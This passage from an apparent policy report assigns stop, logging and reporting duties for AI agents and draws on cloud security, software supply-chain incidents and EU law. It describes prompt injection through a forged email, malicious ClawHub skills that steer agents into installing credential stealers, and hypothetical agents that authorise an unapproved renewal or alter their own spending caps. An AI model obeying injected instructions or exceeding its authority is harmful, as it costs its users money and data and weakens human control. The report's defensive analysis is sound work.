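A complete log of the programmer's assistant would contain her clients' code, her payment details, and messages from people who never agreed to let an AI agent read them. The log of an agent that runs a household might contain medical letters and family arguments. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, under which organisations may collect only the personal data they need. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details and encrypting the rest, but don't establish whether the resulting log can still support a full audit.

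Identifying agents carries its own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use a leaked activity log to learn which people are worth targeting and which services their agents use. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers and endanger people who have good reason to hide their identity.

These are strong objections to requiring everyone who runs an agent to send a full log to a company or the government. Such a duty would expose the private lives of many people who had done nothing wrong, and an operator who wanted to avoid the duty could edit the scaffold and send a false log. But agents run at home can also harm strangers, like the person who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list, and those strangers need a way to find out what happened.

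A narrower duty could require a record of consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, but not of everything the agent reads. For the $900 transfer, the scaffold could record the amount, payee, time, approval and run number, plus a reference to the email that prompted it. The email could stay with the mail company. The programmer could keep the record on her server for, say, 90 days, and would need to send only its latest fingerprint to someone else. If she deleted the record after a complaint, the investigator could not recover its contents but would know it had existed.

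Companies that received the same run number could still combine their records and follow her from one service to another. The scaffold could protect her from routine tracking by giving each company a different number and keeping the list that connects them. But the only copy of the list would then be on a server where she could delete it.

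## How cloud computing divides security duties, applied to agents

The programmer looks after nearly everything on her server, including OpenClaw's settings, its stored credentials and the log. Her hosting company looks after the machine underneath. Cloud companies call this division shared responsibility. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early customers often believed that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would protect any data they put there.

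The cloud division of security duties is a useful starting point for deciding who should have to stop an agent. But cloud companies designed it mainly to keep intruders out, rather than to halt software that misbehaves.

### Who secures what on a rented computer

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. The size of the customer's share depends on what it rents. Google Cloud describes the same progression:

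| What the customer rents | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| A bare server | The building, hardware and network | The operating system and its updates, applications, firewall settings, data and logins |
| A managed platform that runs the customer's own code | All of the above, plus the operating system | Its data, and a share of the application's security and login permissions |
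| Finished software, such as online email | Nearly everything, including the application | Who may log in, and what data to store |

Security duties are divided between the cloud provider and the customer according to who controls each part of the system. A customer who rents a server from AWS can change its operating system, so the customer has to install the security updates. With Amazon's S3 storage service, AWS runs the operating system, and customers only decide who may open their files and how to encrypt them.

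Some duties stay with the customer whatever it rents. Microsoft lists these as data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the devices people log in from). A cloud company can't know, for example, which of a customer's employees should see the payroll. If the programmer moved OpenClaw to a Raspberry Pi at home, she would have no provider to share duties with and would have to secure the hardware too.

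The division of duties is least clear in emergencies. Google Cloud concedes that the duties of provider and customer "aren't easily defined" during an incident, because many incidents require both to investigate and make repairs. Stopping a runaway agent likewise requires both to act.

### Versions written for AI

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that sends it prompts and connects it to other software, and the way people use the service. Whoever runs a layer generally secures it. Microsoft advises organisations to begin with finished products such as Copilot, which it sells and which leave customers the least to secure. The three-layer framework does not mention agents, open-source scaffolds or emergency stops, though Microsoft still used the same layers in 2026 slides about agents.

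The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers agents in much more detail. It has five layers and eight roles, and its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It requires every autonomous agent to allow immediate human intervention. The application's developer builds the override, and the organisation using the agent trains staff and decides when they should intervene.

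CoSAI gives an example with five levels of intervention, from automated guidance to an emergency shutdown ordered by an executive. A safety violation calls for a halt within ten seconds, on the authority of an "incident commander". Organisations running the most autonomous agents should test their kill switches every month or after each deployment.

CoSAI does not always follow its own principle. For the most autonomous agents, the company supplying the agent platform shares accountability with the application's developer. CoSAI also gives framework providers, who supply the software for building and running agents, primary responsibility for safety controls on tool calls. Yet in a separate table, it makes the developer accountable for the application's safety systems and gives the agent provider a supporting role. If an agent made a bad payment, the developer and the provider could each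 cite the passage that assigns responsibility to the other.

OpenClaw's maintainers appear to fit CoSAI's description of a framework provider. But the evidence CoSAI expects from agent providers includes a SOC 2 report, an independent audit of a company's security controls, and people who publish free code for others to run may have no service to audit. The programmer would be the application's developer, governance board, user and incident commander, responsible even for incidents that happen while she is asleep.

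The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has a simpler answer to who is accountable. Its earlier framework spread 247 control objectives across five roles. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The owner here would presumably be the programmer. A victim would then know whom to complain to, but she wouldn't gain the power to cancel a transfer waiting at the payment company.

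OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives more practical advice on stopping agents. It treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, and advises companies to make sure they can do both. When a scaffold runs on a customer's own machine with a remote model, the customer controls the machine and the provider runs the inference. The guide says whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, which is in OpenAI's interest. It is written for companies' security chiefs, and much of its advice assumes the company has a security team.

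Other industry guidance is less specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of AI developers, also calls securing agents a shared responsibility. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that security depends on every party's choices, but does not assign anyone the duty to stop an agent.

### A test for placing a duty

Cloud companies divide security duties mainly by control, which is sensible because nobody can secure what they don't control. But control alone isn't enough to decide who should have the duty to stop an agent. The programmer's hosting company can turn off her server but can't tell what the agent on it is doing, and Anthropic could carry out the June order only by cutting off every user of Fable 5.

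A duty should therefore go to a party that has:

- technical control over whatever has to stop, slow down or produce a record;
- the information to know when to use that control; and
- the ability to act without stopping unrelated users.

Sometimes no party meets all three conditions, and the duty has to be split. The party with the information must then pass it to the party with control, which must act on it. Hugging Face and Modal did this voluntarily during the July attack.

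Companies could avoid duties under this test by limiting what they can do or know. A provider that deleted its logs every hour, for instance, could claim that it lacked the information to investigate. To prevent this, the test should also count controls and records that a party could add at a reasonable cost. A model provider, for example, could build a way to suspend a single key. OpenClaw's maintainers would still fail the first condition, because operators could remove any remote switch the maintainers added.

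### The test applied to three deployments

The table applies the test to three cases: an agent that the model provider hosts, such as OpenAI's Dots; an agent that a company runs on its own systems with a commercial model; and a scaffold like the programmer's. Asterisks mark cells open to dispute.

| Duty | Agent hosted by the model provider | Agent run by a company | Scaffold run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
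| Pausing | Provider, with a pause button for the user | Company | Operator, with the model provider as a backstop* |
| Throttling | Provider | Company for actions, model provider for inference* | Account services for actions, model provider for inference* |
| Revoking access | Provider first, then the account services* | Company | Account services, at the operator's request or on their own evidence* |
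| Logging | Provider | Company | Operator, using a log that is on by default* |
| Reporting | Provider | Company and model provider, each for what it can see* | Account services and model provider; the operator for serious harm she knows about* |

Most of the first column is simple because one company runs the model, the scaffold and the servers. When a company runs its own agents, its administrators can reach the scaffold, and the company can build in precise controls. For instance, NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes a design with a separate kill switch for each agent's workspace.

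Responsibility for revoking a hosted agent's access is disputed because the provider stores the tokens but the mail or payment company decides whether to accept them. The user can also disconnect an account, but may not know that anything is wrong. OpenAI holds a platform that stores credentials responsible for protecting and enforcing the access they give. The provider should therefore act first, since it runs the software that has to request revocation. The mail or payment company must then make sure the token stops working.

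A company can throttle its own agents more sensibly than a model provider can, because it knows whether 50 refunds in an hour is normal, while the provider sees only prompts and replies. If one of a thousand agents sharing an account malfunctions, a limit set by the provider might also slow the 999 that are working properly. The provider should still cap inference, since the company may not notice a fault until it gets the bill.

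Both the company running an agent and the model provider should have to report incidents, because the authority could otherwise miss what one of them knows. The company knows what its agent did to customers' money or data, but the provider may be the only one able to see the same attack across many of the provider's customers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the information gaps between the roles in the EU's AI Act.

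Every entry in the home column is open to dispute. The programmer can pause one job without affecting anyone else, but only if she is awake and knows about the problem. The model provider can reject her key at any hour, but its duty should cover only new output from its own models, since it cannot control queued actions or failover. The maintainers cannot pause anything, so their duty is to design a good stop command long before an emergency.

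She could set a limit in the scaffold herself, but a forged email might lead an agent with unrestricted access to change it. NVIDIA says more generally that a scaffold designed for users to modify cannot reliably block changes to itself. The agent can't change a transfer cap that the payment company enforces. The payment company doesn't know which bills are genuine, so it should start with a low cap and let her change it.

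The account service controls the agent's access, but the operator usually has the information needed to decide whether to cut it off. The service should give the operator a quick way to disconnect the agent, and should suspend the connection itself if a mailbox that normally sends ten messages a day starts sending 3,000. Some of these suspensions will be mistakes, so the operator also needs an equally quick way to restore access.

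Only the scaffold records the operator's approvals, so the logging duty can't go to the model provider, even though the operator could edit the scaffold's log. The maintainers can turn on a short log by default, and the operator can keep it. OpenAI's minimum for companies would suit a home user fairly well. It covers who started the task, which tool the agent used, where the action went, any approval, and the result, with as little sensitive content as possible.

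Reporting is the hardest duty to assign when an individual runs an agent at home. The operator may not know that her agent has harmed a stranger, and if she does, she may be afraid to admit it. The payment company can report a suspicious transfer without knowing that software requested it. It seems reasonable to expect routine reports from companies that already have staff to write them, and to ask an individual to report only serious harm that she knows about. Some incidents would still go unreported, particularly when the agent uses a local model.

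### The Capital One breach

The best-known test of how cloud computing divides security duties came in 2019, when a hacker stole the personal data of about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers and storage from AWS. According to Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach*, the hacker, a former AWS engineer, bypassed a misconfigured firewall in the bank's network. She then used a server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into sending a request on the attacker's behalf. The forged request got her temporary credentials from an internal service available to servers on AWS.

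Under the shared-responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall's settings. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also held the bank responsible and fined it $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for being slow to correct the problem.

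But other AWS customers made mistakes too. *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022) reports that the hacker built a tool that searched AWS for misconfigured accounts, and that she got into those of more than 30 customers. When that many customers leave similar openings, the provider is probably better placed to fix the problem than each customer separately.

Two US senators made this argument in October 2019, claiming that Amazon shared responsibility because its competitors had addressed this kind of forgery years earlier (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). Amazon replied that the forgery was only one of many steps after the hacker had got in, and that other methods could have replaced it (PubKGroup, *Senators Push for FTC Probe into Amazon over Capital One*). Amazon may be right, but making one common route harder to use would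 still have protected customers who had left a firewall open.

In November 2019, AWS introduced a safer version of the credential service that requires software to obtain a session token before making any other request. AWS lists misconfigured firewalls among the mistakes it guards against. At first, customers had to opt in. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that the safer version would become the default for new types of server in mid-2024, more than four and a half years after its launch, and customers could still switch the old version back on. Turning off the old version for everyone at once could have broken software that relied on it, but AWS could have made the safer version the default for new servers much sooner without that risk.

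### Responsibility without control

Critics of shared responsibility, including some at Google, object that it can leave customers answerable for things they cannot manage. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud* quotes Chuvakin and Rosenblatt's complaint that some providers limit how customers can secure a system, then hold them responsible for the system even though the provider can still change it. A Google Cloud post, *It’s time for ‘shared responsibility’ to evolve. Here’s why*, also criticises pushing duties onto customers who lack the expertise to carry them out.

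The objection is stronger for agents. Microsoft leaves customers to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, as in the forged email. The programmer can limit what the assistant may do after reading such an email, but she can't retrain the model to ignore the instructions. Anthropic can train its models to resist them and monitors traffic for attacks, though it acknowledges that these defences are no guarantee. Making the programmer solely responsible would give the company best able to improve the model less reason to do so.

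Google's response to the criticism is "shared fate", in which the provider supplies secure default settings, templates, advice and help with insurance. Google sells some of this help and still holds customers ultimately accountable. But secure defaults are a sound idea, because people tend not to change settings they don't understand. OpenClaw instead ships with permissive defaults.

A provider can also set minimum security controls that customers cannot turn off. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to get into customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores business data. Cybersecurity Dive reported that about 165 customers were potentially exposed. The affected accounts did not require a second proof of identity at login, and some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020. Snowflake maintained that nobody had breached its own systems, but CRN's *Snowflake Customers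 Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* reports that the company said it was working on a plan to require customers to adopt stronger controls, such as a second proof of identity.

Model providers, banks and mail companies can impose minimums of this kind because their services run on their own computers. For example, a payment company could require a second confirmation for every new payee, and users could not remove that requirement by editing OpenClaw. But a business that pays 200 new suppliers a month would find the rule very frustrating, so it would need a way to qualify for a looser one.

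### Where the analogy fails

A cloud customer's software normally follows steps that its developers set in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and discovers that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because renewal is outside its rules. The agent might renew the subscription to help it finish the job. If the supplier and the amount were within its limits, the agent would have acted within its permissions, but the company would have a contract that nobody had authorised.

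An inspector could have found Capital One's open firewall before the theft, whereas inspecting the invoice agent's settings might not have revealed the renewal, because the fault was in a decision the agent had not yet made. Good configuration still limits the damage, but someone also has to watch the agent and be able to interrupt it.

The cloud division also assumes that the provider hosts the software. If AWS suspends a server, the programs on it stop, but OpenClaw keeps running when a model provider suspends the programmer's API key. There also isn't always a contract that settles who does what. The programmer has one with each company she pays, but the stranger whose gym booking an agent cancelled had none with the agent's operator, its model provider or the maintainers.

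The cloud division of duties was designed for organisations that can hire security staff, which home users don't have. Google Cloud admits that even businesses struggle to keep up with new threats without a large security team. A home user won't test a kill switch every month or halt an agent within ten seconds at 3 a.m. She might set a spending limit when she connects her payment account, if the payment company asks her to.

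## How software supply chains handle faults in code already installed

A cloud company can repair a fault on its own servers without asking anyone, but open-source developers usually can't fix installed copies of their code themselves, because those copies run on other people's machines. OpenClaw's maintainers share this problem with the developers of thousands of free components that companies build into their products. Security specialists call this network of shared code the software supply chain, and they have developed several ways to deal with faults in it.

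### Six tools and how far they reach

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. When someone finds a fault in a component, a company can search its SBOMs instead of inspecting every program. AI versions also cover the models in a system and sometimes their training data. A useful SBOM for the programmer's assistant would include the OpenClaw version, every add-on and every fallback model.

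A signed build lets a user check where a file came from. A common scheme, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades the evidence of a file's origin. At level 1, the developer provides a record of how they built the file. At level 2, a hosted build service signs that record. Level 3 adds protections against tampering during the build. None of these levels shows that the code is safe, because a developer can also sign malware.

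In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the developers time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. OpenClaw publicly discloses flaws in software that users install, because users have to update it themselves. It normally keeps flaws in its hosted marketplace private unless they have harmed users or users need to act.

The other three tools withdraw something. A package registry, the website from which developers download components, can remove a file. The company that issued a developer's signing certificate can revoke it, so that computers stop trusting programs signed with it. A blocklist names harmful extensions, and the program that runs them disables them. Firefox, for example, regularly downloads one and turns off the listed add-ons.

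| Tool | New downloads | Installed copies | Running processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Helps buyers reject a faulty version | Shows owners which copies to fix | No effect |
| Signed build with provenance | Can block unofficial files, if the installer checks | Can confirm a copy's origin | No effect |
| Coordinated disclosure | Directs people to the fixed version | Works only if the owner updates | Works only after a restart with the fix |
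| Registry removal | Stops downloads from that registry | No effect | No effect |
| Certificate revocation | Can block installation | Can prevent the next launch | The program usually keeps running |
| Extension blocklist | Can block installation | Can disable the extension | Can disable the extension, but not separate programs it has started |

Certificate revocation and blocklists can disable code that a user already has, but only if the operating system or browser keeps checking for instructions. OpenClaw's maintainers could build such a check for add-ons.

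### Log4j, four years after the fix

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to write logs. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw, later named Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, produced a fix in roughly two weeks, according to ASIS International. But someone posted details of the flaw on GitHub on 9 December, before most users had installed the fix. ITPro's *Log4j* reports nearly a million attempted attacks over the next three days.

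Many developers kept downloading the faulty versions of Log4j. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* cites research by the software company Sonatype, which found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were vulnerable. The share had fallen to 13% almost three years after the flaw was discovered, and was still about 13% in 2025. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counts 299,643,258 downloads that year, so developers downloaded faulty versions nearly 40 million times, four years after safe ones became available.

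Downloads are an imperfect measure because an automated system may fetch the same old file hundreds of times. The security company Veracode examined applications instead and, according to ITPro, found 38,278 that used Log4j in 2023. Of these, 2.8%, or about 1,070, had the original flaw. That is a much smaller share, but it still left many organisations open to an attack that Apache had known how to prevent for two years.

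When installed software stays vulnerable, a fix usually exists. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* found that about 95% of the vulnerable components developers downloaded had a safer version available. Many companies also don't know that they use Log4j, because it came inside another product. A software bill of materials would help them find it, but someone would still have to install the update.

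OpenClaw's users have many more fixes to keep up with. The technology blog Bitdoze counts 300 security advisories for OpenClaw since February 2026. Of these, 153 describe flaws fixed in version 2026.8.1, so an operator who last updated in July may still be running a copy that contains all of those flaws.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

OpenClaw's add-ons, or skills, are folders of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the official marketplace. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills on 31 January. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day, and on 3 February the OpenClaw project announced that it had removed the skills by hand.

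The number of malicious skills reported varies by source and date. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported 341 among the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, about 12%. It reported 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's history and found 1,184 by 5 February. Some of these may be copies, because *Technical Report* (2026), a study of add-on marketplaces, notes that attackers often republish a skill under a new name or account.

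Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. But according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers had inflated download counts to make their skills look popular, so the number of victims could be much lower than the download total.

The clean-up may also have taken longer than the announcement suggested. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 they had collected from ClawHub on 20 April. One account had published 354 of them, the same number that Antiy CERT says the account uploaded on 31 January. Those skills may have stayed online or returned, or the collection may have included archived copies. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the marketplace, 19 labelled malicious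 and four suspicious.

Removing a skill did little to help anyone who had already followed its instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills asked the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. Koi found that on Macs the prerequisite was a program that stole saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It had no Apple developer certificate for Apple to revoke. The installation script also removed the tag that macOS uses to decide which downloaded files to check.

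Antiy CERT told users to delete the skills and change every password and token connected to OpenClaw. Suppose the programmer had installed rankaj, a fake weather tool that copied OpenClaw's settings file and sent it to a stranger. ClawHub could remove rankaj from the marketplace and she could delete it from her server, but the stranger would still have her key for the model provider. Only the provider could revoke that key, probably at her request.

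Koi released Clawdex, a tool that checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. It is similar to a browser's blocklist, except that users have to find and install it themselves. They also have to be careful which scanner they trust, since some of the malicious skills Koi later found posed as security scanners.

ClawHub has since added safeguards. Staff can hide or block a listing and ban its publisher, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. ClawHub also scans skills before people install them, but the scanners often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people then reviewed a sample of 180 skills for the study. The best scanner caught about 61% of the skills they thought needed attention, and the worst about 22%. These rates may not hold across the marketplace, because the sample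 came from only 276 skills with complete records and the reviewers flagged other problems besides outright malware.

Skills are hard to scan partly because their instructions and code may each look harmless alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill that tells the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script sends the file to an outside server. Many legitimate skills also upload files, so a scanner that blocked every upload would block them too.

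### A compromised package

Attackers can also put malware into a component that people already trust. In March 2026, attackers did this to LiteLLM, a widely used Python package that connects software to different model providers. They had obtained a token for publishing its releases after exploiting Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM depended on. The altered releases stole credentials as soon as someone installed them, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

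PyPI received the first complaint about the malicious LiteLLM releases 1 hour 19 minutes after their upload and quarantined them 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version automatically, which means many systems received the malware without anyone deciding to update.

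The quarantine stopped further downloads of LiteLLM from PyPI but did not clean machines that had already installed the affected versions. Uninstalling the package was not enough either. Datadog Security Labs advised companies to assume that all credentials on those machines had been exposed, and to look for other malware the attackers might have left.

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", which stops software from installing any release younger than, say, three days. A cooldown would have protected LiteLLM's users from these releases, but it would also delay urgent fixes such as Log4j's, which users needed to install faster. Some update tools already skip the cooldown for security fixes.

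Provenance checks could also have helped. The attackers published with a stolen token, and PyPI notes that digital attestations can reveal a release that bypassed a project's usual process. This works only if the project publishes attestations and someone checks them. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's safer publishing system after the attack.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It distinguishes between companies that sell products, organisations that support open-source projects, and people who contribute code. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious problems since 11 September 2026.

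| Role | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, such as a company that sells software | Secure design, an SBOM and security updates | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Open-source steward, such as a foundation | A documented security policy and cooperation with authorities | From 11 December 2027 |
| Contributor to someone else's open-source project | None | None |

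Manufacturers and stewards must report a flaw once they know attackers are exploiting it. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the deadlines. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning about the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe security incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. Stewards' duties cover only projects they help develop.

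Manufacturers must report even if they sold the product before the Act applied or no longer support it, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. This reporting duty suits a flaw like Log4Shell, which remains dangerous for years. It would have done much less to contain the LiteLLM attack, because PyPI had quarantined the releases almost a day before an early warning would have been due.

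A steward must be an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* concludes that an individual cannot be a steward and that the Apache Software Foundation very probably is one. The OpenClaw Foundation probably is too, since it supports a project that companies build on. Donations from companies such as OpenAI do not by themselves make a non-profit project commercial under the Act.

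BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a manufacturer as €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The Act exempts stewards from fines, but authorities can require a steward to correct a failure to meet its duties. Those duties concern how the steward develops software and handles flaws, so they do not require it to shut down other people's copies.

### What maintainers can do

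OpenClaw's maintainers can't shut down users' copies, but they run the official releases and ClawHub, and for those they pass the three-part test for placing a duty. A law could therefore reasonably require them to sign releases, publish security notices, set safe defaults and document how to stop an agent locally.

Automatic updates are one default that could be safer. For products under the Act, manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate and let users opt out. OpenClaw leaves automatic updates off by default (*Automatic updates*). If an operator turns them on and runs OpenClaw as a managed service, an update can replace a running process. The updater normally waits for current work to finish, but after 15 minutes it can restart OpenClaw anyway. It then resumes interrupted work where it can, so it delivers fixes but is not a way to shut agents down.

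More automatic updating would also increase the damage from a compromised release. OpenClaw's stable channel already delays each update and spreads it over time, which gives people a chance to notice malware. The maintainers could shorten the delay for urgent fixes, but they should require at least two people to approve each one. Otherwise, someone who stole one person's access could label malware as an urgent fix.

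Few home users will read 300 advisories, so OpenClaw could show a short warning at startup that names the serious flaws in the installed version. It could also download a signed list of malicious skills and disable any installed skills that match. If each copy checked the list locally, the maintainers would not need to know what anyone had installed. Operators could turn the list off, but most would have little reason to.

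The instructions for a local stop could fit on one page, covering the current run, background programs, scheduled tasks and the credentials to revoke afterwards. The maintainers could test them before each release. A programmer who needs to stop her agent at 3 a.m. would find tested instructions more useful than a promise that someone else could stop it.

### When a free project reaches the mass market

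These lighter duties leave a gap if a free project becomes as widely used as a commercial product. OpenClaw gained a huge number of users while it was still largely one person's project. When the malicious skills spread in February 2026, no foundation was running it, and an individual can't be a steward, so a steward's duties probably couldn't have applied to anyone. Its users faced the same danger as if they had bought it from a large company.

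Supporters of the lighter rules can reply that duties should fall on whoever makes money from the software. A company that sells a home computer with OpenClaw installed would be the manufacturer, and would have to check the components it used and provide updates. The same organisation can have different duties for different products. Greenbone's *Cyber Resilience Act and Open Source Software* uses the company itself as an example, since it stewards an open-source security scanner and also sells products based on it.

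Sellers have customers, revenue and a reason to keep staff on call, so this reply works well for copies that people buy. It works less well for hosting, because the Act covers online processing that forms part of a product but generally not a service that people use only through a website. A company that ran OpenClaw agents for its customers would control the servers and could stop the agents, so another law could require it to do so.

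The programmer downloaded OpenClaw for free, with no seller or specialist host between them and the maintainers. The law could cover more of that gap by requiring any project above a certain size to have an organisation responsible for its releases and marketplace. The threshold would be hard to set, because free software has no sales figures and download counts are easy to inflate. It would also have to exempt small projects, or volunteers might stop publishing code that others depend on.

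## Stopping duties in laws already in force

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers finding and fixing flaws in software, not halting an agent that is already running. Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for rules on halting. He included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a type of output. He does not claim the list is complete.

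Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement. This may be a power for public authorities to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. One comes from the EU, one from California, one from Vietnam, and two each from China and Korea. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and the older of the two Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a licence. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, so none would require the programmer's hosting company to suspend her server.

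The ratio of seven to forty makes binding rules look rarer than they are. Perez counts each of thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots separately, and nine other entries are technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of them voluntary. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out those nine gives seven out of nineteen. The count also includes provisions that have passed but do not apply yet, such as the EU's stop button requirement.

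### The EU's stop button

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build a high-risk system so that a human overseer can halt it in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority has the power to operate that control.

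The Act doesn't define a safe state, and defining one for an agent is difficult. If the programmer halts the scaffold halfway through an upload to a client's repository, the client may end up with half-changed code. It may be safest to stop a few seconds later, once the upload has finished.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that this leaves deployers to decide for themselves whether the duty has arisen, relying on instructions that the provider wrote. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped, so the programmer could suspend her assistant in good faith while the mail-forwarding script kept sending.

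The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Article 113*, the rest of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except where the article sets a different date.

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
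|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider of a high-risk system | Build in a way to stop it | Postponed |
| Article 25 | A firm that modifies or repurposes a system | Take on the provider's duties | Postponed |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend use if it may present a risk | Postponed |
| Article 79 | Whoever a national authority orders to act | Correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, within 15 working days at most | Applies |
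| Article 93 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model at the Commission's request | Applies |

The postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education or recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, national authorities can enforce little against an ordinary agent under Article 79, because the article depends on a breach of rules that mostly do not apply yet.

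Some products may escape the stop-button rule for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agent software changes so often that few products are likely to keep this exemption for long, but companies will have a reason to describe each update as minor to keep it.

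### Is the programmer's assistant high-risk?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, and describes the Commission's thinking on the subject as preliminary.

The Act classifies an agent largely by its intended purpose, not by how freely it acts. Paying hosting bills and fixing small faults in code fall outside the eight areas in Annex III, and the assistant is not part of a regulated product, so it is probably not high-risk. In that case, even in 2028 the Act would not require it to have a stop button, although it could empty its user's payment account.

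OpenClaw itself is harder to classify because people can use it for almost anything. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. On that reading, software offered for any job could be high-risk even if a particular owner uses it only to pay bills.

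The programmer is a deployer under the Act because she uses the assistant for her business. A neighbour who ran the same software to pay household bills would not be a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The neighbour would therefore have no duty under the Act to suspend the agent, even if it made the same $900 mistake.

She may also be a provider. She combines a scaffold published by OpenClaw's maintainers with a commercial provider's model, so the complete agent first exists on her server. It is unclear whether installing and configuring these parts counts as developing a system and putting it into service under her own name. This matters little for stopping duties while the assistant is not high-risk, but it would matter much more if she gave it a high-risk job.

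### When an operator takes on the provider's duties

An agent's classification can change without any change to its model. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants. If the programmer had her assistant rank candidates for a coding job, the assistant would probably become high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines make clear that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so she could not avoid this by checking every ranking herself.

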